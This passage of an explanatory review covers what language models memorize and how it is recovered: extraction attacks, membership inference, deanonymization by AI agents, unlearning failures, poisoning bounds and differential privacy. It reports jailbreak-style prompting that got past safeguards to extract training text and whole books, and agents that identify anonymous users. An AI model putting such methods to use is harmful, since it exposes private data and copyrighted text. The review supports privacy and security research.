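A model can memorize only a limited amount of its training data. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured this limit by training hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on random sequences. Random text contains no grammar or facts to generalize from, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. For example, a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits of information, and a model that predicts it with certainty has stored those 11 bits. As the datasets grew, the total amount stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

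The estimate gives an upper bound on how much of its training data a larger model can hold. A compute-optimal model has 20 training tokens per parameter, which leaves 3.6/20 = 0.18 bits for each token. If ordinary text takes about 2.9 bits per token to store (an average loss of 2 nats), the model could memorize at most 6 percent of its training data. Llama 3 8B, with about 1,900 tokens per parameter, could memorize at most 0.07 percent. That is still around 10 billion tokens, or about 100,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. The calculation assumes that large models have the same capacity per parameter as small ones and that they use all of it to store specific texts, which no useful model does.

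Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize individual documents until their capacity is full. With more data, they store less about each document and more about what the documents have in common. This makes it harder to tell whether a particular document was in the training data.

Every model in a compute-optimal series has the same capacity per token, so capacity alone gives no reason to expect the larger models to memorize a larger share of their data, though the absolute amount would grow. This is consistent with the 2022 results, because the larger models there were trained on the same dataset as the smaller ones and so had more capacity per token.

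An average of this kind doesn't show whether a model has memorized a particular password or biography. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models built by Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei and colleagues, tests memorization of specific texts. The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into some of the training sets, controlling the number of copies of each. This let them compare models of the same size trained on the same number of copies of a text in a smaller and a larger corpus.

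The models trained on the larger corpus memorized the inserted text less well. Memorization depended on the text's frequency relative to the rest of the data, so having five times as much other text helped protect it. In six further models, the team inserted the text only during certain phases of training and found that a model could forget text it saw early and never again. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data with more text and placing the sensitive data early in training. Developers can follow the second recommendation only for data they already know is sensitive.

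This differs from backdoors, for which Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant. One possible reason is that their 250 documents all taught the same simple response to a trigger that never appears in clean text. A biography contains many details, and every other biography in the corpus pushes the model toward different ones. In a larger corpus the copies are also further apart, so the model has more time to forget them. But Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text only fourfold at a fixed model size, so part of the difference may come from how the experiments were set up.

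Languages with little text online probably get less of this protection. Luo and colleagues cite earlier findings that, among similar languages, those with less training data tend to show more memorization.

As a real crawl grows, it also picks up more copies and quotations of whatever is popular, whereas Hubble's datasets grew by adding unrelated text around a fixed number of copies. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured memorization of 200 books in a range of open models and found that it varied enormously with model family, model size and the book. In extreme cases, a model had memorized an entire book.

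A 2025 study found that Llama 3.1 70B could produce 50-token passages covering 42 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel with a probability of at least one half, compared with 4.4 percent for the older Llama 1 65B. The two models are almost the same size, but the newer one trained on about ten times as much text. If more training data simply diluted the influence of each book, the newer model would have memorized less of the novel. Meta has not explained the difference. The newer training data may contain more copies of the book, or Meta may have trained on the same copy several times.

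### Repetition and deduplication

Memorization increases much faster than the number of copies in the training data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a passage with one. Removing nine of the ten copies would therefore prevent about 99.9 percent of the passage's appearances in the model's output, if the average holds for that passage.

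In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee and colleagues found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl. They developed two tools to remove duplicates. One finds identical stretches of at least 50 tokens anywhere in the dataset and cuts the extra copies. The other finds nearly identical documents by comparing the short word sequences they contain, and keeps one from each group.

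Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original data and the deduplicated data. When generating text without a prompt, the model trained on the original data copied more than 1 percent of its output from long passages in that data. Deduplication cut this about tenfold, and the models reached the same or better accuracy with fewer training steps. The models were all the same size, and a smaller corpus should by itself slightly increase memorization, so the improvement came from removing repetition.

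Carlini's team tested the same models and found that deduplication lowered the extractable share from 3.6 to 1.2 percent among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies. They suspected that deduplication always misses some copies, because no tool fast enough for such large datasets catches every variant. A passage that starts with thousands of copies can lose nearly all of them and still have dozens left.

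Near-copies of a passage also increase how much a model memorizes it. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues (2026) inserted altered versions of a passage into training data and measured how much each added to the memorization of the original. A lightly altered version contributed up to 80% as much as an exact copy. Standard deduplication misses many such versions, for example when dozens of newspapers each publish a slightly edited version of the same news agency report.

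The same gap applies to popular books. A developer who keeps only one full copy of a bestseller still has the excerpts, reviews and fan pages that quote it. Liu and colleagues found that a book's coverage rose with its number of Goodreads ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Web quotations may not account for all of the coverage, though. The team searched two public web datasets, each of around 4 trillion tokens, for the longest matching runs. About 13 percent of the runs longer than 150 words were in neither dataset, even when the search ignored case and punctuation. All but one of the 81 books were in at least one of two well-known collections of pirated books.

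Deduplication cannot stop a model from memorizing a text that occurs only once, and some theorists argue that accuracy on rare cases requires such memorization. Developers also deliberately reintroduce repetition by training several times on text they value. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times, but on less than half of its Common Crawl text. A person named in one Wikipedia article therefore appeared in the training stream more than three times, however carefully OpenAI had removed duplicates.

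## What can be recovered from a trained model about people and texts

Most memorization tests start from a known training passage, but an outsider normally has no copy of the training data and can only use the model through a chat window or a paid API. They might try to recover training text, find out whether a particular record was in the training data, or have the model infer facts about someone that appear in no document. Increasing model size does not make all three easier to the same degree.

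### Recovering text without the training data

Early attacks that extracted training data from language models recovered far more text than researchers could verify. Researchers checked each candidate passage from GPT-2 by hand with web searches and confirmed only about 600, so until 2023 the attacks seemed to recover very little. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the models' public training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Copied text made up 0.2 to 1.4 percent of the output. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct copied 50-token sequences, which can overlap, so a copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them.

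The team then tested models whose training data was secret, comparing their output with nine terabytes of web text. Across six model families, the largest model produced 1.6 to 4.7 times as many distinct sequences as the smallest. In the GPT-Neo and Pythia families, every size trained on the same dataset, so the models differed mainly in number of parameters. Families trained for longer also leaked more, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that repetition contributes to this. In a separate test, models that made more passes through their data leaked a larger share of it.

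Copied passages made up only 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's output, against 0.85 percent for a related model with less conversational training. But with prompts designed to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, the team recovered over 10,000 distinct training passages for $200. Of the attack outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9 percent contained real details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. That rate does not apply to ordinary conversations.

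The standard memorization test would have missed nearly all of this text. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the openings of the 1,000 longest passages it had already produced, it completed 3.5 percent correctly. Its sister model completed 75 percent, so post-training had apparently hidden the text, as it did in Llama 3.1 405B.

### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial models have more safeguards now, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, still recovered long stretches of books from four of them. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Unlike the fine-tuning study by Liu and colleagues, they supplied no plot summaries. They also used a much stricter measure, which counted only nearly exact passages of at least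 100 words in the right order. The table gives their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, while the other two models did so only after repeated attempts to get around their safeguards. The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the most successful run, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but this is weak evidence of how much of the book it had memorized.

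Claude produced nearly all of two copyrighted books, the *Harry Potter* novel and *1984*, but such results are not typical of books in general. The team mostly chose titles that an open Meta model was already known to have memorized heavily, and most attempts still recovered 10 percent or less. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none of them could continue even its opening. The companies have not published the models' sizes, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models leak more.

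### Phone numbers in another language

A test of personal details does allow a comparison by size. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, collected English web passages that led up to an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle. They gave seven models the 200 tokens before each detail, first in English and then in translation. Searches for a sample of the translations found no copies online, so the models had probably never seen them. The table shows how many of 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers each model completed correctly:

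| Model | Emails, English prompt | Emails, French prompt | Phone numbers, English prompt | Phone numbers, French prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 267 | 42 | 138 | 3 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 442 | 70 | 256 | 4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 167 | 78 | 161 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 242 | 136 | 197 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

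The first three models were trained on the dataset that contains these passages, and the share of emails they completed in English rose from 5.7 percent at 1.3 billion parameters to 15.5 percent at 6 billion. Larger Llama and Qwen models also leaked more than smaller ones. In French, the attack's success depended more on the training languages than on model size. GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English, gave 17 percent as many correct emails in French as in English, while the multilingual Qwen2.5 7B gave 64 percent.

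Some of the correct emails may be guesses, since addresses often combine a person's name and employer. Phone numbers are harder to guess, so they are better evidence that a model can reproduce in one language details it memorized in another, even though far fewer of them carried over.

The attack also depends on knowing the page's wording. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English prompts without translating them, the models gave only about a quarter to a third as many correct emails and handles. Someone who has the page's exact text can usually read the phone number on the page, so the danger is greater when the owner has deleted the number but copies of the surrounding text remain.

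### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on letters from its HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a patient's letter was in the data learns that the patient used the clinic.

A low loss on the record is not enough to show this, since the text may just be predictable. The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for predictability with reference models, which the attacker trains in the same way as the target model. About half of them train on data that includes the record and half on data that does not. The attacker measures the record's loss in every reference model, fits a bell curve to each half's losses, and compares how probable the two curves make the target model's loss, ℓ:

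Λ = p(ℓ | record included) / p(ℓ | record left out)

Suppose the loss averages 2.9 in models trained on the record and 3.0 in those that were not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.85, the likelihood ratio is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125) = e, or about 2.7. A loss of 2.85 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.

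Researchers usually summarize an attack's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test this attack at scale, with 128 reference models for each attack. They first trained every size once through a compute-optimal amount of web text:

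| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The researchers had expected similar results at every size, because the amount of text grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The AUC varied, but with no steady trend, and it stayed below 0.7. Small differences between training runs may explain part of the variation, since the attack often classified the same record differently when the order of the training data changed.

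Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million documents. At any fixed false-positive rate, the attack identified more of the larger models' training records. Memorization also increased with model size.

Repeating training data also raised the AUC. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, with the same total number of training tokens. With 140 million parameters, ten passes through the data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

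A record can be identifiable as training data and still be hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be in a model's training data, of which 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

An outsider cannot train 128 copies of a leading commercial model, so real attackers would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Attacks that need less computation often do little better than chance. Some studies reported higher accuracy because they compared training text with text written later. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) write in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* that a simple classifier can tell such sets apart almost perfectly using only which words occur, without any access to the model. In their own experiments,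 membership scores were only slightly better than the model's probabilities for picking a training passage's true continuation from a set of candidates.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

A model can also infer facts about people that no document states. For example, someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this maneuver. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, income and sex. The first guess was right in up to 85 percent of cases, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelers. Commercial anonymization software did not prevent this, because it left in slang and other clues.

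The researchers did not know who the users were, so they worked out the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, sometimes with a search engine. The test therefore covers only attributes that a careful person could infer. They also checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found that they had memorized only a few common links and quotations.

A model can expose memorized text only if it was in the training data, but it can infer personal information from any text it is given, including a post written yesterday. Deduplicating the training data therefore doesn't protect against inference. This risk grows with the model's general knowledge and its ability to combine clues, both of which developers are trying to improve anyway.

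An AI agent can sometimes identify a person from the details left in a text after names and links are removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had an agent search the web for each person. It correctly identified 67 percent of the users, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. These users had not been hiding their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most. In a more realistic test, on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully confirm them.

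In a larger test, the team had models match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, meaning that 99 percent of proposed matches were correct, the models correctly matched 45.1 percent of the people (their recall). An older statistical method matched 0.1 percent at the same precision.

This precision assumes that everyone the attacker looks for has an account in the pool. If only a share π of them do, then

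precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here R is recall, W is the share of account holders whom the attack matches to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without an account whom it matches to one. Suppose R is 45 percent and W and F are both 0.5 percent. Precision is then 99 percent if everyone has an account but only 47 percent if one person in a hundred does. An attacker can raise precision by proposing only the most certain matches. In a test on Reddit histories, recall was at least 9 percent at 90 percent precision even when only one person in 10,000 had a match.

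Giving the model more time to reason raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0 to 45.1 percent at 99 percent precision but made no difference at 90 percent precision. Extra reasoning does not change what the parameters store, so memorization alone cannot explain the gain. Lermen and colleagues think the models had probably trained on Hacker News, so memorization may still have contributed.

More recent models can name an author from a single text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 68 percent of peer reviews and 31 percent of meta-reviews, which summarize other reviews. Models also did well on private texts whose authorship had never been public, so they could not have memorized who wrote them. They may still have drawn on what they learned about the authors from other writing. If so, larger training sets would also make identification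 easier, because they would cover more people's work.

### Refusals, filters and unlearning

Developers can train a model to refuse requests for memorized text, or add separate software, called an output filter, that blocks certain answers. These safeguards work better against accidents than against determined attackers. ChatGPT's conversational training made copied text about 40 times rarer in its output than in its sister model's, but did not stop the $200 attack. Ahmed and colleagues recovered three quarters of a novel from Gemini even though its interface had a filter against reciting copyrighted text. GPT-4.1 sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier.

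A filter that looks for exact matches with protected text also misses near-copies, and Staab and colleagues cite evidence that models often output memorized text in slightly altered form. Filters are even less useful against inference. An inferred location such as "Melbourne" matches no protected passage, and the steps of identifying someone (summarizing posts, searching, comparing candidates) look like ordinary work. Lermen and colleagues therefore doubt that AI companies can reliably block such identification.

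Unlearning is meant to remove the information itself. Training a new model without the data is certain to work, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every complaint. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model's parameters, for example by training it to make the unwanted text less probable. These methods may not remove the information completely. Nazare and colleagues cite a finding that a fact deleted in English typically survives in Spanish or Chinese.

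Rounding a model's parameters can also undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 percent after the team rounded each parameter to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. These methods change the parameters so little that rounding often erases the change. Anyone who can download a model can round its parameters, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can prevent this.

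### How regulators and courts treat memorized data

European privacy law does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a trained model counts as anonymous. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, disagreed in an opinion that December, saying that regulators must decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of getting it through queries, is "insignificant", considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

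By that standard, a model is not anonymous just because it refuses ordinary requests. An attack that costs $200 is surely a means someone might use. The board also listed resistance to extraction and membership inference among the evidence regulators can consider. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data or even the model. The test covers people whose data went into training, but not someone whose posts are only given to the model to analyze, although privacy law may still apply to whoever runs the analysis.

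Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, whose chatbot had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that both the lyrics stored in the model and those in its answers were infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the images it was trained on.

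In two US cases decided in 2025, judges found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. The book experiments provide such evidence, at least for a few famous titles. If Lemley and Cooper are right that US courts will ask how easy extraction is, the results for Gemini and Grok, which continued the novel on request, may matter more than Claude's nearly complete copy.

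## Whether accuracy at scale must conflict with privacy and security

Refusals, filters and unlearning are applied after a model has learned the unwanted text. A developer could instead change training so that no single text or contributor has much influence on the model, which would limit both poisoning and memorization. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that such protection necessarily makes a large model much less accurate.

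They start from three premises. The first is that accuracy requires a very large number of parameters. The second is that it requires more text than trustworthy sources can supply. They estimate that English Wikipedia contains about 4 billion words and all books roughly 10 trillion, whereas a billion people typing 300 words a day produce about a thousand trillion in a decade. Developers therefore train on text from strangers, some of them malicious. The third premise is that honest people differ so much that a malicious contributor does not stand out. For example, honest people give different names when asked to complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is".

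The premise about parameters looks weaker than it did in 2022. Google's Gemma 3 1B, with 1 billion parameters, gets 71 percent of a set of school science questions right, while GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, gets 51 percent. The premise about data has held up better, because although other models now write much of the training text, those models learned from text that people wrote.

### What a poisoned average can hide

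Training consists largely of averaging. For each example, the computer calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the parameters to lower the loss on that example. It then adjusts the model by the average gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore study a simpler problem. Each of N users submits a list of d numbers, one per parameter, and f of the users are malicious. The problem is to determine how closely any method can estimate the average of the honest users' lists.

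If no list is longer than Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), no method can guarantee an error smaller than

fΔ / (N − f)

Suppose one of 1,000 users is malicious, and 999 users submit −1 while the other submits +1. If the malicious user submitted the +1, the honest users' average is −1. If the malicious user submitted a −1, the honest users' average is about −0.998. The data look the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 0.001 in at least one of them.

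The number of parameters affects this bound only through Δ. If a typical entry is about 1, a list of d entries has a length of about √d. For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that the squared error cannot be reliably kept below a million. This figure is the sum of the squares of a trillion errors of about 0.001 each. The error per parameter is the same as in the one-number example, so the bound does not show that relative error grows with model size. An attacker might still do serious harm with many small errors, but showing this would need a separate argument.

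Differences between honest users matter more. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that learning can withstand poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. They reasonably consider that condition unrealistic for language.

The bound also depends on the share of malicious users, so it shrinks as honest users join. It therefore does not explain Souly and colleagues' finding that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned samples.

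The first version of *SoK* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) also contains a bound for a setting that seems closer to a backdoor attack, in which the attacker wants the model to fail on one particular input. The attacker needs a number of poisoned examples at most proportional to the size of the dataset divided by the model's VC dimension, the largest number of examples that this type of model can label in every possible way. The intuition comes from linear models, in which each example pulls the parameters in only one direction. If there are more directions than examples, the clean data leave some directions untouched, and a single poisoned example can control one of them.

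In compute-optimal training, this bound stays constant if the VC dimension grows at the same rate as the parameters, which would fit the measured poison count. But the bound also rises when a model of fixed size trains on more clean text, and Souly and colleagues found almost no such rise when the amount of clean text varied fourfold. The agreement may therefore be a coincidence.

### Differential privacy

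Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, A(D) the model that a randomized training method A produces from D, and O any set of possible models. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and O,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 2, one record can make an outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, and at ε = 8 about 3,000 times. The δ allows for rare outcomes that exceed this factor, and developers usually set it to at most about one divided by the number of records. If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a record was in the training data, then, ignoring δ, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 88 percent at ε = 2 and 99.97 percent at ε = 8. This limit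 holds for any attack, including future ones.

The standard way to achieve this is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm picks a random batch of B records and calculates a separate gradient for each one. It then clips the gradients, scaling any longer than a limit C down to length C, which caps each record's influence on the step. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, divides by B and adjusts the parameters. Software called a privacy accountant calculates ε for the whole run from σ, the number of steps and the chance that a given record enters a batch.

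*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) explains why many researchers expected differentially private training to fail for large models. The noise vector is about σC√d long, so it grows with the number of parameters d, while no clipped gradient is longer than C.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a bound that applies to every private method of averaging, not just DP-SGD. For some set of users' lists, the expected squared error is at least proportional to

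dΔ² / N²

leaving out a logarithmic term and a factor that depends on ε and δ. With Δ at about √d, this becomes d²/N², and they conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. But this again adds up the errors of all parameters. The error per parameter is about √d/N, or 0.001 for a trillion parameters and a billion users.

That calculation is too optimistic for real training, which has to spread one privacy budget over thousands of averages. Gradients that point in different directions also partly cancel, so their average can be much shorter than Δ and easier for noise to obscure. The bound therefore does not determine how many users a trillion-parameter model would need.

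### Why rare cases may require memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a different reason for a conflict that does not depend on the number of parameters. He defines a learner as having memorized an example's label if it is much more likely to give that label after training on data that includes the example than after training on the same data without it. He proves that when many kinds of case are rare, the most accurate learner has to memorize some examples that will never be useful.

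Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patient letters to choose among ten treatments, and the model can learn which treatment a condition needs only from an example of that condition. There are 300 uncommon conditions, each affecting 0.1 percent of patients, and 10,000 very rare ones, each affecting 0.001 percent. The other patients have common conditions. On average, about 110 uncommon conditions and 99 very rare ones appear in exactly one letter.

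Memorizing a letter about an uncommon condition helps with one future patient in 1,000, while memorizing one about a very rare condition helps with one in 100,000. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of letter, because each condition appears only once in its training data. If it ignores all 209 letters and guesses, it mistreats about 10 percent more of its future patients. Memorizing them all avoids this loss but also stores 99 patients' treatments for almost no benefit.

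Feldman calculates a similar loss of accuracy for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind of case is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate.

His other examples show how this loss of accuracy changes with scale. He limits memorization so that training on an example can raise the probability of its label by at most one half. With 5,000 kinds of case, the limit lowers accuracy by 3.5 points at 10,000 examples and by 1.5 points at 50,000. With 25,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, it lowers accuracy by 3.1 points. More data therefore reduces the accuracy lost to privacy if the variety of cases stays the same, but hardly does so if variety grows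 along with the data, as it probably does in a web crawl. The loss can also differ between groups in the same dataset. If a group with 10,000 examples shares a dataset with a similar group that has 50,000, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy.

The theorem is about labels, however, and memorizing a label is much less harmful than memorizing a whole letter. Differential privacy also restricts it much less. If a model has seen a condition once and ten treatments were equally likely beforehand, differential privacy at ε = 2 allows it to name the right treatment up to 74 percent of the time (7.4 × 10 percent). If the letter contains a random seven-digit phone number, the same guarantee limits the average chance of producing it to about 7 in 10 million. In principle, a private model could therefore learn a good deal from single examples without being able to recite them.

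Later theory supports the argument but does not show how much it matters in practice. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites an information-theoretic proof that learners must memorize individual rare examples, but says it is unclear whether the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

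### What private pretraining costs

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how privacy changes the best use of computing power. They trained models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, varied the privacy noise, and fitted a function that predicts the loss. They assumed that each person contributes one text.

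At 10^22 operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, instead of 20. The extra computing power goes into larger batches, because the noise stays the same size while the sum of the gradients grows with each record added to the batch.

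Extra computing power also eventually stops helping. With 100 million people's texts and ε = 1, the loss barely improves beyond 10^20 operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. Reducing the loss much further requires more people's texts or weaker privacy. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a 1-billion-parameter model well would take texts from about a billion people at ε ≈ 10.

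Google used an updated version of these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model and the largest open one pretrained entirely with differential privacy. According to the VaultGemma Team's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, or 53 trillion tokens in all, about four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset. Without differential privacy, the same computing power could train a compute-optimal model with roughly 50 billion parameters.

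The large batches kept the noise small. With σ at 0.61 and C at 1, the noise in each step has a length of about 19,000, but dividing by the batch size reduces it to under 0.04. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1.

The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. But VaultGemma is much less accurate than similar models without privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had it write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The table combines their results with Google's:

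| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% | *VaultGemma* |
| Choosing the likeliest ending | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% | *VaultGemma* |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% | *VaultGemma* |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% | Ramesh and colleagues |
| Correct claims, articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% | Ramesh and colleagues |

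VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on trivia, as Feldman's argument would predict, because many facts appear in only a few texts. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though the articles appeared on Wikipedia after GPT-2 was trained and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. Privacy does not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training method. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma and has twice as many parameters, also got about half of its claims right on both subjects.

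VaultGemma had about 13 training sequences per parameter, so it is consistent with the claim that private training needs more records than parameters. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 13,000 trillion tokens, far more than Common Crawl contains. Nobody knows whether larger models need the same ratio, but private training at the size of today's leading models looks infeasible with current methods and data.

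### Private fine-tuning of public models

Li, Tramèr and colleagues, however, used DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, at ε = 3 and ε = 8, on models pretrained without privacy. The larger models performed better, even though they received more noise. When turning tables of data into sentences, GPT-2 at ε = 3 scored about 62 on a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with about 65 for an older type of model trained without privacy. Adjusting fewer parameters, which reduces the total noise, did not reliably help.

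Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* In the worst case, the extra loss from privacy grows with √d/(εn), where n is the number of examples. They prove that d drops out of the bound if the gradients lie mostly in a few directions, because noise in the other directions hardly affects the loss. A few directions did account for most of the gradients in the language models they examined during fine-tuning. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have, and pretraining from scratch may well use many more directions.

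This result is the best evidence against the idea that protecting privacy necessarily reduces accuracy more in models with more parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and that the model can still leak anything it memorized during pretraining. They are right, but the guarantee may be enough for a hospital that only wants to protect the patients' letters it uses for fine-tuning.

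Private fine-tuning also seems better at teaching a task than at teaching facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data and had it write about AI. Without privacy, 37.7 percent of its claims were correct, up from 32.9 percent before fine-tuning. With privacy, the figure was 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8, so the model gained little or nothing. Facts may be harder to learn privately because only a few examples contain any particular fact, while every example helps to teach the format of an article.

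In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the original small GPT-2 on invented facts. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. This result probably overstates the problem for large datasets, since the published frequencies add up to 580 statements per pass, far too few to average out the noise.

### One sequence or one person

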